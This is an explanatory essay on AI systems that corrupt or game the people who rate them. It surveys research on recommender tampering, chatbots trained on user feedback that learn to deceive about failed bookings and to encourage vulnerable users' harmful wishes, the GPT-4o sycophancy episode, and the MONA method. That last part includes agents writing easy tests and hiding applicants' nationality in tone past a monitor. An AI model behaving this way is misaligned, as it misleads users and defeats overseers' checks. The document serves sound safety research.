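Alice's first request was already a higher-order preference, since she was telling the assistant which of her later wishes to ignore. She withdrew it with her second request. Designers could tell the assistant to accept the withdrawal only if the assistant had not influenced her decision. But by then it would have spent months helping her choose her meals, and neither of them could say with confidence what she would have wanted without that help.

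## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Alice, Bob and Diana are fictional, but many real systems learn from what their users click on or rate. To show that such a system corrupts its judges, researchers would need evidence for three separate claims: that ratings favor answers that please people, that the system changes the people who give the ratings, and that it does so because the change raises its reward. If a system flatters people without changing them, only its reward rule is flawed. A system can also change people for reasons unrelated to its reward.

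Researchers first looked for the incentive in simulations of recommenders, the systems that choose which articles or videos a person sees. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh used Q-learning to train a simple media recommender on simulated users, and it learned to make recommendations that changed the users' tastes. Evans and Kasirzadeh also argued that remedies for similar kinds of tampering would not work here.

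In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and others compared recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. In one comparison, the recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 by its users' changed preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, the first score fell to 5.28 and the second rose to 6.21. This is the familiar problem with scoring each moment by the person's values at that moment, which here favored the recommender without the penalty.

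These simulated users change according to rules that researchers wrote. The simulations show that ordinary learning methods can find and exploit such rules, but not that real people's tastes follow them.

### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question in chatbots. Developers have usually paid annotators to judge a model's answers, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users cost nothing and help a company personalize its product. User ratings also give the model more to exploit, because users often reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, whereas the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it.

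Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot answered, and a third model played the user and rated the answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more answers like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which works with separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same question. They repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

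They used four tasks:

| Task | What the simulated user brings | What earns high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, table or room, which the booking tool fails to make | No mention of the failure | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
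| Advice on an action | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because he then has a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of its advice on actions. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

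At first, every simulated user gave ratings that a chatbot could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would rate an honest answer above encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of users. The exploitable ones had traits suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others were independent-minded. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even without being told that these users were gullible.

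A hypothetical calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that 98 percent of users rate good advice 0.8, while the exploitable 2 percent rate it 0.3 and rate encouragement 1.0. Giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.79. Giving the exploitable users encouragement instead raises the average to 0.804. The difference is small, but if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, training still rewards it for treating them differently.

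The small difference also makes the behavior hard to find. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. When only 2 percent of the therapy users were exploitable, the scores did not differ at all.

### Remedies that made the manipulation subtler

Williams and colleagues first tried to remedy this by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. But they improved the chatbot's test scores, so a developer relying on the tests might conclude that the problem was gone.

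The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A user would soon discover a missing ticket, but she might never realize that the chatbot had talked her out of a trip because its tool was broken. In the therapy conversations, the filter detected harmful answers fairly well, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline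 conversations that passed the filter.

They also let some trained chatbots write out their reasoning before answering. The chatbots almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, even when they had to misread her situation to do it. This reasoning is weak evidence about intent, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But it suggests that a developer can't rely on reading it to catch the problem.

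This experiment best supports the claim about reward, out of the three. The chatbot behaved well before training, and afterward it showed the bad behavior that the training had rewarded. The experiment did not test whether ratings favor pleasing answers, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They assumed this, and argue that it only has to be true of a small minority of real people.

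The experiment is weakest as evidence about whether people's values change. Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because they think the older term suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. In therapy talk and political questions, the chatbot mostly approves of what the user already wants or believes. In the booking task, it deceives the user, which counts as reward-generator corruption in the broad sense but does not change her values. The advice task comes closest to changing the user as a judge, because the chatbot persuades him to do something that makes his later ratings more favorable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

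Each simulated user took part in only one short conversation. In the main experiments, the chatbot was trained on one or two exchanges at a time, so it could not have earned more reward by persuading users slowly. The therapy and political conversations had only one exchange each, so training on approval of single steps would not by itself have prevented the flattery. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce much more harm. They attribute this to the weakness of their method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

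They did not test real users, which would have been expensive and, for some of these tasks, unethical. They cite instead a study from the same period by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about whether factual and coding answers were correct. Later evidence from real people covers other parts of the problem, and includes one case that was a commercial accident.

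### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

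OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On May 2, 2025, it followed with *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which described the training in more detail.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes the model more likely to write responses that these signals rate highly. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

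Several checks failed to stop the release. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

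The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. Apart from the evaluations that didn't test for sycophancy, the expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users being pleased.

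Afterward, OpenAI said it would treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' judgments, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even minor updates. It also said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help reduce flattery that people come to resent, just as a long horizon helped in the clickbait example. But a system can also increase long-term satisfaction by making people easier to satisfy. Whether OpenAI's change is an improvement depends on how the company measures satisfaction and how much the model can influence it, and neither account explains these.

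The episode is good evidence that real users' ratings can favor pleasing answers. OpenAI says so, and the A/B test supports this. The evidence that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and did not describe a version of the update trained without that data.

Neither account measures any change in the users, who had the new model for only a few days. The training may not have rewarded such a change. If the reward signal came from ratings that people had already given, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the model could only learn what those people had liked, since nothing it wrote in training could change them. Changing users would raise the reward only in a later round, if users changed by one version supplied the ratings for the next.

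### What flattery does to a real person

The GPT-4o episode did not show how sycophantic answers affect the people who read them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a signature.

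In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues set up one version of the chatbot to approve and another to disapprove. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

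| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. People trusted the reply less when they thought a machine had written it, but it influenced them just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who received disapproval.

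Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the approving chatbot more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. The "dependence" in the title is based on these stated intentions, since nobody tracked whether people came back.

Real people give higher ratings to answers that take their side, and a single conversation can change how they judge their own conduct. The size of the change is less certain, because the experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from disapproving replies that persuaded people they had been wrong. The experiments also measured only judgments about one conflict, right after the conversation. Such judgments can change without a change in values,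 since a person can become surer that she was right in a quarrel and still value honesty and her friends as much as before.

Cheng and colleagues gathered the ratings after the conversation, so they can't tell which of two reasons explains the higher scores. A participant might like the approving reply because it matches what she already thought, or because it changed her opinion and she now judges it by the new one. Only the second would give a chatbot a reason to change her. They also didn't test whether reward leads chatbots to flatter users, since they chose which chatbot would do so. They only infer that training on users' satisfaction has probably already made commercial models more sycophantic, though the GPT-4o episode supports this.

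### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Experiments can show how flattery affects people but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product. Language models classified the conversations, which kept the text private. On a four-level scale, more than 95 percent of the classifications were within one level of a human's.

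They describe a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgments, the potential is severe when a user systematically hands her moral decisions to the chatbot.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, the largest category of use.

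In the summaries of the value-judgment cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude answered with verdicts such as "toxic" or "narcissistic," and the users seldom pushed back. In other conversations, people asked Claude what to do at almost every step, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations showing moderate or severe dependence came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

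A person who relies on Claude to tell her what is right has no independent standard for rating its advice, so her thumbs-up partly reflects Claude's own judgments. This is a problem even if Claude never tries to change anyone.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that in 0.048 percent of conversations, roughly 700 in the sample, people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018 percent, people had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found no case in which Claude had visibly distorted someone's value judgments. But their method could detect such distortion only if the person recognized it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not object to the change.

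They examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users who had actually adopted false beliefs also gave better ratings than average, but those who had made judgments or taken actions that weren't their own gave much worse ones.

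This is roughly the pattern to expect if corruption raises the reward only when the judge doesn't notice it. Part of the pattern follows from the method, though, because regret was one of the signs that marked an action or judgment as not the person's own, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful answers.

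Over the same period, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that training on user feedback caused the rise, although Anthropic had recently released new models. The increase took place over several months, and it may reflect changes in who gave ratings or in how willing people were to confide in a chatbot.

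Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward signal used in training would encourage disempowering answers. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as rewards. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that a standard preference model scored highest. If the preference model favored disempowering answers, choosing from a larger number of answers should have selected them more often.

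The rate hardly changed in either direction. The preference model sometimes ranked a disempowering answer above a better one, but unlike the raw ratings, it didn't strongly favor such answers. The prompts were artificial and the classifications were noisy, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may explain why it didn't favor validation as users did. OpenAI said its primary reward signal had provided a similar restraint until the April update gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more influence.

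## Approval given one step at a time

A chatbot gains by changing its users only if their later ratings count toward the reward for what it does now. Designers can therefore shorten the period over which an agent counts its reward instead of choosing a different judge. A myopic agent, which works only for the current step's reward, gains nothing from changing the people who will judge later steps.

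Suppose the household assistant needs a whole day to persuade its owner not to mind the mess. It earns nothing that day and 1.0 on every later day, while cleaning earns 0.7 a day. Over ten days, persuasion earns a total of 9 and cleaning earns 7. If only today's rating counts, persuasion earns 0 and cleaning earns 0.7, so the assistant cleans.

The assistant can still gain by misleading the owner as she is today. For example, it can push the mess under the bed if she rates the room without looking there. A step can also be too long. If the talk takes an hour and she gives her rating in the evening, she will already be indifferent, and the assistant will get its 1.0 the same day. To prevent this, the step must end before the agent can change the person who rates it.

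### What a shorter horizon changes

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which an agent adds up reward. Researchers had disagreed about how it affects the incentive to influence people. Some wanted to keep systems myopic, some gave examples of influence that pays within a single step, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects:

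- **Ability:** A system can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if it trains over only five.
- **Payoff:** Influence often costs reward at first, and a short horizon may end before the system recovers the cost. This is why converting Bob pays only from the third step.
- **Hidden costs:** Some influence pays at once and does harm later. A short horizon leaves the harm out of the calculation.

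The first two effects favor a short horizon, and the third favors a long one. Clickbait is an example of the third. Suppose ordinary news earns a reward of 5 a day from a reader, while clickbait earns 8 on the first day but leaves her so disillusioned that anything she is shown afterward earns only 2 a day. Clickbait then earns more over one day (8 against 5) but less over three (12 against 15). Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

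They conclude that no horizon is certain to remove every incentive to influence people. A short horizon also prevents work whose benefits take time to appear, such as teaching.

### Adding the overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which keeps the short horizon but still takes later consequences into account. An overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, rates each action by its expected long-term benefit. The agent receives this approval immediately, as part of the reward for that action.

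Let s be the state of the world, a the agent's action and r the reward. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

MONA trains it to maximize only

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The later rewards have dropped out, so any foresight in the agent's training has to come from the overseer.

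Suppose the household assistant could also spend today repairing the vacuum cleaner, which earns nothing today but raises the later ratings from 0.7 to 0.9. The table compares the options over ten days without discounting. The owner's approval is her estimate of how much each action improves the nine later days, compared with cleaning today.

| Action today | Reward today | Reward on later days | Owner's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
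|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Repairs the vacuum cleaner | 0 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Talks her out of minding the mess | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent talks to the owner, a purely myopic agent cleans, and the MONA agent makes the repair. The MONA agent avoids the talk as long as the owner sees no benefit in it, even if she doesn't recognize it as manipulation.

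Farquhar and colleagues prove the point about incentives with causal diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues. For an ordinary agent, the paths from an action to the rewards the agent is maximizing run through every later state and reward, while for a MONA agent they run only through the current state, reward and approval. Because current approval still matters, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

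The MONA paper therefore doesn't offer the method as a cure for sycophancy, since a single flattering reply can earn a high rating. Flattery can also change the judge as a side effect, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A chatbot that flatters for today's rating may thus face a more self-satisfied judge tomorrow, even though that prospect added nothing to today's reward.

The proof concerns what the agent has reason to do, but a trained agent may not act exactly on those reasons. Krueger and colleagues' agents counted only immediate reward, yet they sometimes learned to give it up for reward at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee that the behavior will never appear.

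### Tests on code, loans and a small grid

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where an agent could set up an exploit at one step and benefit from it at a later one. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but the researchers did not tell it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method. They told the agent to be a bad programmer because the original model was already too good at these problems to improve much.

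The ordinary agent learned to write tests so easy that incorrect programs could pass them. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

Filan (2025) questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers. Filan argued that easy tests, if correct, should earn full marks at the first step, so a myopic agent has no reason to avoid them. Lindner answered that it has no reason to seek them out either, and that the rating model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment shows that MONA can work with an imperfect rater, but part of the success may come from the rater's unplanned preference for thorough tests.

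The second setting involved invented loan applications. The agent first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

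The ordinary agent exceeded that limit. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in them. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance. The researchers ran each method five times.

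In the third setting, an agent on a four-by-four grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by interfering with the camera. Approval was calculated from how well an agent behaving as intended would do from each position, sometimes with random errors added. With accurate approval, one-step agents behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to interfere with the camera.

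When approval was very inaccurate, one-step agents often failed at the task and needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed. When the interference was more complicated, agents could plan further ahead without discovering it. Outside a toy world, designers won't know how complicated the easiest exploit is, so they would have to guess a safe horizon.

The researchers also started one agent with a policy that always interfered with the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior because the new rewards no longer reinforced it. Since the agent began with the exploit, the result can't be explained by the agent never having tried it.

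None of these agents changed a person's values. The programming agent came closest to corrupting its judge, since it wrote some of the tests for its later work. The experiments support the general claim that a short horizon removes the reward for preparing an exploit, but extending that claim to human judges depends on the theory.

### Approval that depends on results

Since forecasts can be wrong, a designer might base approval on what actually happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that they did not train further, and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

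This is also the experiment most like manipulating a person, because the agent gained by influencing another decision-maker. The agent trained for only one step at a time, but the approval for each step already included the later result.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | Very safe, but rules out plans she couldn't carry out |
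| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Allows better plans than her own, if she can see why each step helps |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, predicts the result | The forecaster may predict a high reward that comes from an exploit |
| She finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge her into completing an exploit |
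| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments. But a person's own forecast can also make approval depend on the later result. In the interview, Filan described an objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and its overseer correctly imagines that the finished book will sell well. She may approve of the paragraph without realizing that the book will sell because it is effective propaganda.

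Filan's own example is closer to reward-generator corruption. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and content. She foresees that she will give the chemical a thumbs-up once she feels this way, takes this as a good sign, and gives it a thumbs-up now. The AI then has a reason to make the next chemical a little stronger, even though it looks only one step ahead.

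Lindner didn't dispute the story itself, but thought such cases unlikely. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high rating won't reward the first step, and one who understands how it comes about will disapprove. The danger arises when she foresees the high rating but not the bad way of reaching it. Filan thought this could easily happen if an AI hands its work to a company or another program, because the overseer might know what the helper is aiming for without knowing how it will get there.

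Suppose the owner in the household table bases her approval on the ratings she expects to give later instead of on what she wants now. Talking her out of minding the mess would raise nine later ratings from 0.7 to 1.0 each, so she would give it an approval of 2.7. That is higher than her approval of the repair, so the MONA agent would talk her out of minding. A one-step horizon therefore doesn't determine whether the owner judges the future by her present or later values. To avoid relying on her later values, she has to judge the predicted future by her present ones, as in Hibbard's rule.

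### What the protection costs

A MONA agent can surpass its overseer, because people can often recognize a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn if she took over afterward. If the agent always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, it earns at least as much as the expert from any starting situation. It can earn more because it takes the best next step even when she would have chosen another.

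The MONA paper also proves that if approval perfectly scores each step, assuming the best possible later actions, MONA finds the best policy for the original reward. But if that reward is flawed, the best policy for it may be the exploit. Approval that reproduced all the foresight of ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore remove MONA's loss of performance along with its protection against the exploit.

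Unless the overseer has perfect foresight, the agent will miss good plans whose early steps look useless to them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37," which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. A MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it from human approval.

Filan thought this example overstated how much the approach limits performance, since strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He considered some opening moves that Go programs discovered to be better examples, though people could often see the point of those too after looking about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to measure how far it could surpass the amateur, which would give a much clearer idea of the limitation than arguing from single moves.

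For present-day systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend trying better monitoring before MONA, because developers can still detect and correct most exploits. They make an exception where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Their examples of much more capable systems are hypothetical, so the case for accepting MONA's drawbacks depends on how soon people lose the ability to notice what their systems are doing.

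Real training would also need far more approval than people can give by hand, so developers would probably train a model to give it. Heath ran a small test of this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). He first checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents on the grid. The ordinary agents exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agents, with ideal approval, never exploited it and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

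Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behavior, the other estimated the chance that it was part of an exploit, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. In his best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most set-ups only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. With longer training, it might learn the task, or learn to exploit the camera or the classifiers' errors.
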